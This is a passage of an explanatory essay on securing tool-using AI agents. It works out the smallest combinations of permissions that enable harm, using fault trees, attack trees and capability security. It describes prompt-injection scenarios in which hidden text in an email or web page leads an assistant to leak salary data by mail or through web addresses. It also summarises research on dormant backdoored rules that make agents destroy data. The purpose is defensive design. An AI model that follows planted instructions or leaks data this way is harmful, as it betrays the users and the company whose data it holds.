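# Designing agent permissions by finding the minimal combinations that enable harm

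## What does it mean for a harm to need a combination of permissions?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. A tool is an operation outside the model, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or sending mail. The model receives a description of each tool and produces a structured request. The software around it runs the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count any such request as a tool invocation if it makes an outside system "read, write, compute, transmit, transform, retrieve, or act on information". Reading belongs on that list because what an agent reads can change what it does next.

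An agent's permissions are the calls that the surrounding software allows it to make. Some permissions are harmless on their own but allow a lot of harm when combined. One way to design agents is to list the smallest combinations of permissions that make a given harm possible, then remove at least one permission from each combination.

Suppose a company gives an office assistant four permissions:

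- *m*: read incoming mail
- *w*: fetch any web page
- *s*: read the salary files
- *e*: send mail to any address

The harm to prevent is salary data reaching an outsider because of an instruction planted in something the assistant read. This definition is deliberately narrow. An assistant that mails the salary table to the wrong person by mistake also leaks data, but that needs only *s* and *e* and would call for a separate analysis.

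Suppose an outsider sends the company a message that looks like a supplier's invoice but contains, in white text on a white background, a request to look up the salary table and mail it to a certain address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message (*m*), opens the salary files (*s*) and sends the table to that address (*e*). Nobody stole a password, and the company had allowed every one of those calls. Without *m*, the message never reaches the assistant, and without *s*, there is nothing to send. Without *e*, the assistant could still leak the table through web access (*w*) by requesting a web address with the salary figures written into it, which whoever runs the site can read in the log. A web page can also carry the planted request, so *w* can replace either *m* or *e*, and the example has more than one harmful combination.

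Real assistants rarely get all their tools from one designer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Developers connect through one shared contract and no longer build a separate integration for every tool, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. The main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes of July, and the directory for the Claude assistant alone lists over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The mail tool may come from one supplier and the salary tool from the payroll department, and neither knows what the other has installed. In a March post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote that a mail-search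 tool "isn't safe or dangerous on its own", and that the risk comes from the session in which a user has combined the tools.

### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the problem to models taking in all text as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), which leaves them unable to reliably rank instructions by where they came from. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a well-built query keeps them apart. A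 language model only predicts the next token, so there is no such separation to enforce. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it, and the model may follow it.

In October 2026, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, much like the invoice in the example.

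Withholding a permission has the same effect however an attacker phrases a message. Making the model more resistant to attack also helps, but may still leave some risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's July 2026 results, in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for an earlier model. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate a little above 2 percent (the usual 95 percent bound is 3 divided by 129), assuming future attacks resemble those tested. An attacker can also make as many attempts as they like through an inbox.

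The case for looking at permissions long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The staff later wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a system directory, so they gave it permission to write files there. That directory also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing file.

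Hardy writes that the compiler's code was correct but "became wrong when we added home files license". Neither the licence nor the user-supplied file name was harmful without the other. The compiler ran with authority from both the user and the system, and could not mark which of them a given write relied on. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that someone else steers into using them for that person's ends. Hardy's colleagues tried adding a call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

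The office assistant is a deputy of the same kind, since it has the employee's access to salaries and reads text written by an outsider. It is a worse one because the author of a planted message can supply a whole plan, while Tymshare's user could supply only a file name. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which prompt injection amounts to giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. This assumption is pessimistic about any single message, but it greatly simplifies the analysis because designers need to work out only what the model's permissions would let an attacker do, not how the model will respond to hostile text.

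### Why least privilege does not settle it

The standard remedy for excess permissions is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, say that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply this to email. An agent that only has to summarise a message doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting. If the system withholds those tools while the agent reads, an instruction planted in the message can't make the agent use them.

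When the employee wants only a summary, least privilege protects the salaries completely. But if the employee asks the assistant to read a query about pay, look up the figure and reply, the task needs *m*, *s* and *e*, and least privilege grants all three. The principle tests whether the task needs each permission, but not whether the permissions are dangerous together. Iyer and Babu concede a similar limit in their own risk labels, which grade each tool separately, since a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with others.

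Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, comes closer. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and no single accident or breach of trust opens it. A harm that needs three permissions is like a lock with three keys, and the company in the example has given all three permissions to the same agent.

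### Skills, permissions and tokens

Hardy's own remedy was the "capability", a word that writers on agents use for different things. Often it means a model's skill. Iyer and Babu use it this way in their introduction, for whether a model can pick the right tool and fill in valid arguments. In their title, however, it means access to tools, which is a matter of permission. Willison's "lethal trifecta of capabilities" also concerns what a system lets an agent reach. Withholding a permission doesn't change the model's skill, and a more skilled model can do more with the permissions that remain.

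In capability-based security, the tradition Hardy wrote in, a capability is a token that both identifies an object and allows its use. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. (Linux and Android also use the word "capabilities", but Duffy (2015) warns in *Objects as Secure Capabilities* that theirs are closer to ordinary access control.) With tokens, the Tymshare accident cannot happen in the form it took. The compiler holds a token for the statistics file, and the user hands over a token for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing file has no token for it and gains nothing by typing its name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different, and gave the first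 formal account, for programming languages, of what it means to be free of confused-deputy attacks.

The remedy only partly carries over to agents. The compiler's fixed code determines which token goes with which output, but in an agent the model makes that choice at every step, based on text an attacker may have helped write. An assistant with valid tokens for the salary files and for outgoing mail can therefore still email the files. Tokens are more useful for withholding access, since an assistant without a token for the salary files cannot open them under another name.

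### Permission and authority

Withholding *s*, the permission to open the files, prevents a leak only if the assistant cannot get their contents another way. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which covers what a program may do directly to an object, from authority, which covers every effect the program can cause, including effects through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission, and neither has broken a rule.

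Someone in the office may well play Alice's role. Suppose a payroll clerk can open the salary files and answers colleagues' questions by mail. The assistant, now without *s*, follows a planted instruction to ask the clerk for the table (*e*). The clerk replies with the table, which the assistant reads (*m*) and then sends outside the company in a second message. Removing *s* took away the assistant's permission to open the files but not its authority over the data, because it could still get the table through the clerk.

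An administrator can read permissions off a list, but authority also depends on how everybody along the route behaves, which nobody can fully predict. Miller and Shapiro show that one can still compute a cautious bound on authority from the arrangement of permissions. In the systems they describe, a program gains access only through existing connections, so if no path joins two parts of the system, neither can ever affect the other by the ordinary rules. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of permission, authority and several such bounds. The bound is of little use for the office assistant, because permission to mail any address connects it to everyone with a mailbox, and the analysis can conclude only that it might affect them.

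Miller and Shapiro also find it unclear whether least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they use two Unix commands to show that the access a program needs depends on how it receives its files. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. Because the user could have typed any names, the program must be able to open every file the user can. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the same copy, but the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them on already open, so the program needs access to nothing else. Permission *e* resembles `cp` because the assistant must be able to write to every address in order to answer whichever one turns up.

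### The claim and its assumptions

A condition is anything that must be in place before the harm can happen. In the example the conditions are permissions, but "the model follows planted text" could also be one. A minimal harmful set is a set of conditions that enables the harm but no longer does if any one of them is removed. Let M₁, …, Mₖ be all the minimal harmful sets. A blocking set B shares at least one member with each of them (B ∩ Mᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i). The claim under examination is that removing every condition in B makes the harm impossible.

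Suppose the harm were still possible after the removal. The remaining conditions would then form a harmful set. Conditions can be dropped from this set one at a time, whenever the set stays harmful without them, until every condition left is necessary. Because the number of conditions is finite, this process ends, and it leaves a minimal harmful set made up entirely of conditions that survived the removal. But the list contained every minimal harmful set, and each of them lost a member, so no such set can exist.

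The idea has some support in practice. Willison has collected dozens of data-theft attacks on commercial AI products and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data left, which removed one condition and kept the others. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. Yet in December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods of stealing data from Copilot, a product on Willison's 2025 list, none of which need a click from the victim. Because the logic of blocking sets is sound, any doubts must be about its assumptions.

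The list of combinations must be complete, which is hard to prove. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and that to prove it has been met, "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated". Hardy's colleagues would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and they had the source code. The same check is harder for an agent, because it chooses its sequence of calls as it runs.

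Adding a permission must never make a harmful set harmless. Ordinary permissions almost always meet this condition, because an agent can leave an extra permission unused and do whatever it could do before. The condition fails for anything that acts by itself. Suppose the company installs a filter that blocks outgoing messages and web requests containing salary figures, and counts it as a fifth item in the assistant's set. A tester who checks only all five together finds no leak, concludes that every smaller set is also safe, and lists no harmful combinations. If somebody then removes the filter, the other four items allow a leak that isn't on the list. The proof above is still valid, but the list it relies on is incomplete. The usual fix is to treat the absence of a safeguard, such as "no filter on outgoing data", as a condition of the harm.

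A removed condition must also stay removed. This requires enforcement, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers say plainly that their annotations do not provide it, because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The agent must also have no way to get the condition back. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this problem by asking whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X. To answer, one checks whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. An assistant that has lost *s* but can still write a persuasive message to the administrator who grants permissions may be only one step from regaining it.

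## How are the minimal harmful combinations worked out?

Safety engineers were looking for dangerous combinations long before AI agents existed. A missile or a reactor can usually survive the failure of one part, so its designers look for groups of parts that would be dangerous if they failed together. In 1962, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree to find such groups in the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Security analysts later adapted the idea to deliberate attacks and called the result an attack tree. To build either kind of tree, an analyst starts from the harm and works backwards to the conditions it needs.

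Checking parts one at a time is easier but misses combinations. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis after an early calculation produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success. Until the Challenger accident in 1986, it relied instead on methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which usually considers the failure of a single component. Grading the risk of each of an agent's tools separately has the same limitation.

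### From the harm to its conditions

To build a fault tree, an engineer writes the unwanted event at the top and asks what would directly cause it. An OR gate joins the causes to the event if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them if all are needed. The engineer then does the same for each cause, stopping at events that need no further explanation, such as a valve sticking shut. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has a small example in which two pumps send water through one valve to a reactor. The water stops if the valve fails closed OR if pump 1 AND pump 2 fail.

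Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts an attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways to reach it on the branches below. A thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange beforehand for someone to install it badly. These are alternatives, so an OR joins them. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires listening to the owner's conversation AND getting the owner to say the combination aloud. Schneier marks each of the lowest entries, the leaves, as possible or impossible and passes the marks up the tree. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is, and an AND node only if all of them are.

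Prices can be worked out from the bottom of the tree up in a similar way. An OR costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND costs the sum of its branches. In an example Schneier invented, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the safe's combination. If the owner pays that person more, raising the necessary bribe to $80,000, the price of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can use threats instead.

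Two analysts can draw different trees for the same attacks. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines the meaning of a tree as the list of attacks it contains, where an attack is a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal. Two rules flatten any tree into such a list. The first merges an AND with any AND nested inside it. The second replaces an AND that contains a choice with one copy of the AND for each alternative. The paper's example, a tree of ways to get a free restaurant meal, flattens into six attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk also prove that two trees contain the same attacks exactly when these rules, applied forwards or backwards, turn one tree into the other. Analysts with different trees for the same agent can therefore flatten both to check whether they contain the same attacks.

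### The office assistant's tree

For the office assistant to leak the salaries, a planted instruction must arrive by mail (*m*) or on a web page (*w*), the assistant must open the salary files (*s*), and the data must leave by mail (*e*) or in a web request (*w*). If the model is assumed to follow planted text, the tree is:

Harm = (*m* OR *w*) AND *s* AND (*e* OR *w*)

Choosing one permission from each bracket gives four combinations:

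- *m*, *s*, *e*
- *m*, *s*, *w*
- *w*, *s*, *e*
- *w*, *s*, *w*

An assistant with permission to fetch web pages can fetch any number of them, so the last line needs only *w* and *s*. The two middle lines also contain *w* and *s*, plus a permission the attack doesn't need. Removing those two lines leaves the minimal harmful sets {*w*, *s*} and {*m*, *s*, *e*}. Of the 16 possible subsets of the four permissions, five are harmful, and each of them contains at least one of these two sets.

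The pair is easy to overlook because the harm has three stages and seems to need three permissions. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to compare the company's salaries with figures on an industry website. An attacker has planted an instruction on that site for the assistant to request a web address containing the salary table. The attack needs no email, because the assistant both receives the instruction and sends out the salaries through *w*.

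Mauw and Oostdijk would keep both copies of *w*, because someone who performs an action twice may have to pay for it twice. One copy is enough for standing permissions, but both would matter if a person had to approve every web request, since the attack would then need two approvals.

The blocking sets can be found by working out which removals make each part of the formula false. The middle part becomes false if the company removes *s*, the first bracket only if it removes both *m* and *w*, and the last only if it removes both *e* and *w*. The minimal blocking sets are therefore {*s*}, {*w*, *m*} and {*w*, *e*}. Removing only *w* would still allow the attack by mail, while removing only *m* would still allow the attack through the website.

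An analyst who has only the two minimal harmful sets can find the same three blocking sets by taking every choice of one member from each and dropping any choice that contains a smaller one. Applying the same procedure to the blocking sets gives back {*w*, *s*} and {*m*, *s*, *e*}.

Minimal sets describe what could happen, not what caused a particular accident. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) links the two by proving that when the events of one minimal set, and no others, have occurred, each counts as a cause. If salaries leaked through *m*, *s* and *e*, an investigator would have no reason to single out the mail tool. The paper also notes that minimal sets are typically large in robust systems, because designers avoid letting a single failure bring the system down. By that standard, a harmful set of only two, such as {*w*, *s*}, is a weakness.

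### Two meanings of "cut set"

Engineers and security researchers use the same words for opposite things. In the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that causes the top event, which makes it a minimal harmful set. A minimal path set is a smallest combination of events whose absence guarantees that the top event won't happen, which makes it a blocking set. The pumping system has two minimal cut sets, the valve alone and the two pumps together. Its minimal path sets are the valve with pump 1 and the valve with pump 2, because water flows as long as the valve and either pump work.

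*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses "path" for an attacker's route to harm and "cut set" for what stops it, as a security analyst would. This reverses the engineering usage, in which a path is a route along which the system works and a cut breaks the system.

### Choosing the cheapest blocking set

Suppose the company estimates how many hours of staff time it would lose each week without each permission: 8 for *m*, 3 for *w*, 12 for *s* and 5 for *e*.

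| Permissions removed | Cost in hours a week | What the assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 12 | Read and send mail, browse the web |
| *w*, *m* | 11 | Look up salaries, send mail |
| *w*, *e* | 8 | Read mail, look up salaries, draft replies for a person to send |

The company loses the least by removing *w* and *e*, and the most by removing *s* alone, which is the smallest blocking set. Both blocking pairs contain *w*, so the choice between them depends only on whether reading mail is worth more than sending it. Removing *s* would become the best option if *s* were worth less than 8.

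Adding up the losses assumes that they are independent. An assistant without *w* and *m* has lost both of its sources of outside information, which may be worse than the sum of the two separate losses. With only three sets to compare, the company can estimate the loss from each set as a whole.

The safe order is to find the blocking sets first and then work out their costs. Passing the defender's costs up the tree, as Schneier does with the attacker's, might seem simpler, but Mauw and Oostdijk show that it is unreliable, because two trees with the same attacks can give different answers. Under this rule, an AND takes the lowest cost among its branches, since breaking one is enough, and an OR adds up the costs of its branches, since all of them must be broken. Suppose the cost of *s* falls to 2. On the original formula, the rule correctly gives 2. On the flattened version, (*w* AND *s*) OR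 (*m* AND *s* AND *e*), it gives 4, because it counts the cost of removing *s* twice.

The company must also be able to remove the permissions separately. In an electrical example in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, one minimal cut set consists of a relay and three timers. If the timers are identical, a shared defect could disable all three, so two failures would be enough and the set becomes "essentially a 'double'". Similarly, if one office-suite login supplies *m*, *s* and *e*, a single click on "allow" completes a minimal harmful set, and the company cannot withdraw *e* without losing the other two.

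### When the order matters

An ordinary AND requires several things to happen, in any order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines a sequential AND, or SAND, whose parts must happen in a fixed order. In the paper's example, an attacker wants full control of a file server. In one route, the attacker exploits the file-transfer service to upload a list of trusted machines, uses that trust to run commands, and then attacks the server's memory. Each step depends on the one before it, so this route needs a SAND. Another route exploits flaws in a login program and in a code library, in either order, so an ordinary AND is enough. The paper represents each attack as a graph in which ordered steps follow one another and unordered steps run side by side.

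In the office assistant's case, the sending has to come last, but the planted instruction may arrive before or after the assistant opens the salary files. The employee may have asked for the salary table first, for an honest purpose, and the hostile message may turn up while the figures are still in the text the model is working from. The full tree is therefore:

Harm = ((*m* OR *w*) AND *s*) SAND (*e* OR *w*)

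If the assistant holds all its permissions throughout the work, order doesn't affect the minimal harmful sets, because the assistant can use the permissions in whatever order the attack needs. Order matters if permissions change during the work. Suppose the assistant sends all its mail in the morning, then permanently loses *e* and *w*, and opens the salary files in the afternoon. It has held every permission on the list at some point, but it never had the data and a way to send it out at the same time. An analyst who ignores order would wrongly call this arrangement harmful. This mistake is on the safe side, because ignoring order can add false alarms to the list but cannot remove a real attack from it.

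### How hard the calculation gets

Each additional permission doubles the number of subsets, so 30 permissions have more than a billion. Flattening a tree avoids checking them all, but the list of minimal harmful sets can still be very long. If a harm takes ten steps and either of two tools can perform each step, the 20 tools give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal harmful sets. With 20 steps and 40 tools, there are more than a million. There can also be many minimal blocking sets, even when there are few harmful ones. If ten separate pairs of tools are each harmful, there are ten minimal harmful sets but 1,024 minimal blocking sets, because the designer can remove either tool from each pair.

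Finding the smallest blocking set is the hitting set problem in computer science, which is NP-hard even when every minimal harmful set is a pair. So no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Giving permissions different weights cannot make the problem easier, since the original problem is the special case in which all weights are equal.

The smallest harmful set can also be hard to find. *A Near-Term Quantum Computing Approach for Hard Computational Problems in Space Exploration* (2012) notes that simple software can find it in a pure tree, where each basic event appears once, but that the problem becomes NP-complete when events repeat. (NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check.) In the office tree, for example, an analyst working up from the leaves would count one permission each for the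 way in, the data and the way out, and conclude that the smallest attack needs three. It needs only two, because *w* appears twice. Web access and other general-purpose tools can do many jobs, so they are likely to repeat in the tree of almost any capable agent.

Many real harms are a single series of stages, with a list of tools for each. Finding the minimal blocking sets for these harms doesn't require solving a hitting set problem, because removing every tool for one stage stops the harm. A harm with five stages therefore has at most five minimal blocking sets, however many tools the agent has. The best stage to block is the one whose tools, taken together, are easiest to do without. The ten-step harm above has 1,024 minimal harmful sets but only ten minimal blocking sets. The hard cases are harms with many routes that share only some of their conditions.

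For those cases, one option is to search only for small combinations. *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* (2015) describes a search for sets with no members, then one, then two, and so on up to a chosen limit, excluding any set that contains one already found. Every set it finds is minimal because the search has already dealt with all the smaller ones. An agent with 30 permissions has only 4,526 subsets of up to three members. However, the search misses any harm that needs more conditions than the limit allows.

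Another option is to store the tree more compactly as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flow chart that tests one condition at a time and ends in "harm" or "no harm". It keeps only one copy of any part that repeats. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) describes how to extract minimal cut sets from such diagrams. Collecting the conditions that are true along each path to "harm" produces some sets with unnecessary members, so the algorithm builds another diagram that contains only the minimal sets. Like the proof about blocking sets, the algorithm assumes that adding a condition never makes a harmful set harmless.

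An analyst may not need the whole list. Barrère and Hankin (2020) point out in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2020* that a large fault tree can have hundreds of minimal cut sets, which makes it difficult to decide which deserve attention. They look for the most probable one. That problem is also NP-complete, but they convert it into a form that general-purpose solvers handle well. The solver is given requirements it must meet and preferences that each carry a penalty if broken, and it searches for the solution with the lowest total penalty. In *Fault Tree Analysis* (2020), they report that their open-source tool is effective and efficient.

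The least disruptive blocking set can be found using the same format. The requirements are that at least one member of each minimal harmful set is removed, and the penalties reflect how much the agent loses with each permission. Researchers have also built software that lists all the minimal solutions, such as the program in *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (2025). These methods should easily handle an agent with a few dozen tools and a handful of listed routes.

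None of this software can add a branch that the analyst left out. Schneier advises people to list every attack they can think of, give the tree to someone else and repeat, possibly for months, but concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". The *Fault Tree Handbook* describes a classroom exercise about a pressure tank that bursts if its pump runs too long. Students most often erred by jumping straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch, and so missed a relay whose failure alone could burst the tank. In the handbook's calculation, that relay accounts for 86 percent of the probability of a burst.

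### Conditions that nobody can reliably remove

Some analysts have begun to draw these trees for systems built on language models. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a healthcare assistant that reads patient records and calls outside tools. It builds a separate tree for each of three harms: interference with medical procedures, leaked records and loss of access. In a simplified tree for leaked records, the attacker must first control what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then inject a prompt. A SAND (sequential AND) joins the two stages. Conventional hacking, attacks on the model and manipulative prompts often converged on the same few points in the system, where one defence could weaken several attacks.

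Nagaraja and Bahsi treat a defence as making an attack step harder, and they compare packages of defences by how much each reduces the ease of an attack relative to its cost. A blocking set, however, protects the system only if its conditions are completely removed. A login check that stops most intruders does not remove the condition "an intruder gets in", because some still can.

The difference is central to Matsuoka's analysis, published in August 2026. It concerns latent compromise, in which a hidden rule lies dormant in many agents until something activates it and they start destroying data. The rule could sit in the model itself, in an agent's stored memory or in an add-on. Matsuoka identifies six conditions that every version of the attack needs:

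- *I*: somebody has planted a harmful rule
- *D*: the rule survives until the attacker needs it
- *T*: something the agent observes activates the rule
- *A*: the software around the agent allows the harmful action
- *W*: an important target is within reach of that action
- *U*: detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage

The attack must also reach many agents. The rule can spread in a widely used model or add-on (*R*ᵢ), or through shared memory and settings after release (*R*ₛ). In both cases an activating message must then reach the agents (*R*ₜ). Alternatively, compromised agents can infect one another (*R*ₚ). If *C* stands for all six common conditions together, the three attack paths are:

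- Planted before release: *C* AND *R*ᵢ AND *R*ₜ
- Planted after release: *C* AND *R*ₛ AND *R*ₜ
- Spread between agents: *C* AND *R*ₚ

Removing any one of the six common conditions blocks all three paths. A defender who leaves those six in place has to remove *R*ₚ, because it is the only other condition that the path between agents needs. The defender must also remove either *R*ₜ or both *R*ᵢ and *R*ₛ to block the other two paths. The model therefore has eight minimal blocking sets: the six single conditions, {*R*ₜ, *R*ₚ} and {*R*ᵢ, *R*ₛ, *R*ₚ}. Scanning models before release deals with *R*ᵢ but leaves the path through shared memory open, and filtering out activating messages doesn't stop agents from infecting one another.

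Matsuoka warns that "not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable", although the six single conditions look equally good on paper. A defender may fail to remove *I*, *D* or *T*, because that requires recognising a hidden rule or its trigger, or knowing where everything in the system came from. For *A*, an independent program can check each action and refuse the forbidden ones, even if the model is compromised. Read-only storage can protect the targets in *W*. Backups that the agents can't reach can limit the lasting damage in *U*, but can't prevent the first deletions. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets doesn't count as enforcement, because a compromised model can ignore it.

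The same problem appears in the office example if "the model follows planted text" becomes a fifth condition, *p*. Training can only make *p* less likely, but {*p*} would still look like the best blocking set, because every minimal harmful set would contain *p* and removing it would take away no useful permission. The calculation can exclude {*p*} by giving *p* an infinite weight, which leaves {*s*}, {*w*, *m*} and {*w*, *e*} as the sets to choose from.

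Matsuoka's formulas specify what an attack would need but don't estimate how likely it is. Researchers have demonstrated the individual mechanisms, but Matsuoka found no public report, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that combined them all. The blocking sets also work only if there are no routes to harm outside the model, and Matsuoka proposes testing whether an agent that has lost an ability can rebuild it by combining other tools. The office tree would fail this test, because if a payroll clerk answers questions by mail, {*m*, *e*} is harmful without *s*.

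## Why can permissions that are safe alone be unsafe together?

An analyst who draws a tree starts from the harm and must think of every way to reach it. The office assistant's tree missed a route because it left out a payroll clerk who answers questions by mail. The opposite approach starts from the permissions. The analyst lists the individual steps that each tool makes possible, and a program works out everything that follows from them. If the list is complete, the program finds every route, including combinations of steps that nobody had thought of.

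Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, builds a model of this kind for AI agents. It consists of points, some of them forbidden, and rules that lead from some points to others. A point can be a permission or something the agent obtains by using its permissions. Each rule has one or more inputs and applies only when all of them are present. (This structure is called a directed hypergraph. An arrow in an ordinary graph connects only two points, but a rule here can connect more.) In Spera's example, a travel assistant starts with two points, understanding a request and reading the customer's profile. Eight rules add ten more points, from searching for flights to offering a discounted package. The rule for the package needs a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote.

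### Working forwards from the permissions

The office assistant has the permissions *m* (read mail), *w* (fetch web pages), *s* (read the salary files) and *e* (send mail). Three further points describe what can happen as it works: *i*, a planted instruction is in the text the model is working from; *d*, the salary data is in that text; and *f*, the forbidden leak. With the clerk included, the rules are:

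1. *m* → *i*
2. *w* → *i*
3. *s* → *d*
4. *m* and *e* → *d* (ask the clerk, then read the reply)
5. *i*, *d* and *e* → *f*
6. *i*, *d* and *w* → *f*

The closure of a set of permissions is everything obtainable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter, which starts at the rule's number of inputs, and keeps a queue of points to process. For each point in the queue, it lowers the counter of every rule that needs that point. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires and its output joins the queue. Suppose the company has removed *s* and *w*, so that the assistant can only read and send mail:

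| Point processed | Counters that fall | New point |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Rule 1 from 1 to 0, rule 4 from 2 to 1 | *i* |
| *e* | Rule 4 from 1 to 0, rule 5 from 3 to 2 | *d* |
| *i* | Rule 5 from 2 to 1, rule 6 from 3 to 2 | None |
| *d* | Rule 5 from 1 to 0, rule 6 from 2 to 1 | *f* |
| *f* | None | None |

The closure of {*m*, *e*} contains the leak. The program assembled the route to the leak from rules 1, 4 and 5, and no single rule describes the whole route.

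The minimal harmful sets are now {*w*, *s*} and {*m*, *e*}, and removing *s* alone no longer protects the salaries. The company has to remove one member of each pair, which gives four minimal blocking sets: {*w*, *m*}, {*w*, *e*}, {*s*, *m*} and {*s*, *e*}. Based on the earlier figures, removing {*w*, *e*} still takes the fewest hours, at 8 a week.

The calculation is fast. Each point enters the queue at most once, and each counter falls at most once per input, so with a thousand rules of three inputs each, the counters fall at most 3,000 times in total. This speed depends on assuming that a point stays available once the agent has reached it and that no rule requires something to be absent. Like a tree with ordinary ANDs, the model can therefore raise false alarms when permissions change during the work, and it can include a safeguard only by stating its absence as a condition, such as "no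 filter on outgoing data".

In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) translates the model into Datalog, a database query language whose rules have the form "if all of these hold, then so does that". The link between such rules and hypergraphs is decades old, as Spera acknowledges. The translation lets a company use long-established database methods for updating query results after a small change, so it need not recompute its whole safety audit when it adds one tool.

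### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Three elements are enough to show Spera's central result. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be permissions, let *f* be forbidden, and let the only rule be that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together lead to *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ cannot apply the rule, so its closure is {*u*₁}, which is safe. Likewise, {*u*₂} is safe. But the closure of {*u*₁, *u*₂} is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe because it contains *f*. Spera therefore calls safety non-compositional, meaning that showing each part of a system is safe does not show that the whole system is.

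The example depends on a rule with several inputs. If every rule had a single input, anything reachable from two combined sets would trace back through a chain of rules to one starting permission. One of the two sets contains that permission, so that set could reach the same point on its own. So if both sets were safe, their union would be too.

Checking permissions in pairs is not enough either. Without the clerk, *m*, *s* and *e* are harmful together, although any two of them are safe. A security team that approved every pair would miss this, and could also create the problem by dividing the three permissions between agents. A minimal harmful set of *k* permissions can be split between two agents in 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways that leave each agent safe on its own, which makes 3 ways for three permissions and 511 for ten. *Safety as Computation* (2026), a follow-up paper, gives this number as a minimum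 for any rule with *k* inputs that leads to a forbidden point. That claim is too general, because if *u*₁ also led to *u*₂ in the three-point example, *u*₁ would be unsafe alone and the pair could not be split into two safe halves.

Spera accepts that security researchers have studied this phenomenon for decades. For example, *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) examines networks of computers that have each passed a separate security assessment. Suppose one machine holds top secret and secret files, and another holds secret and confidential ones. Each is secure enough to keep its own two levels apart. If a cable connects them at the secret level, an attacker can move a top secret file down to secret on the first machine and then down to confidential on the second. The attacker has to defeat both machines, but neither needs to be as secure as one that holds both top secret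 and confidential files.

### Pooling the permissions of several agents

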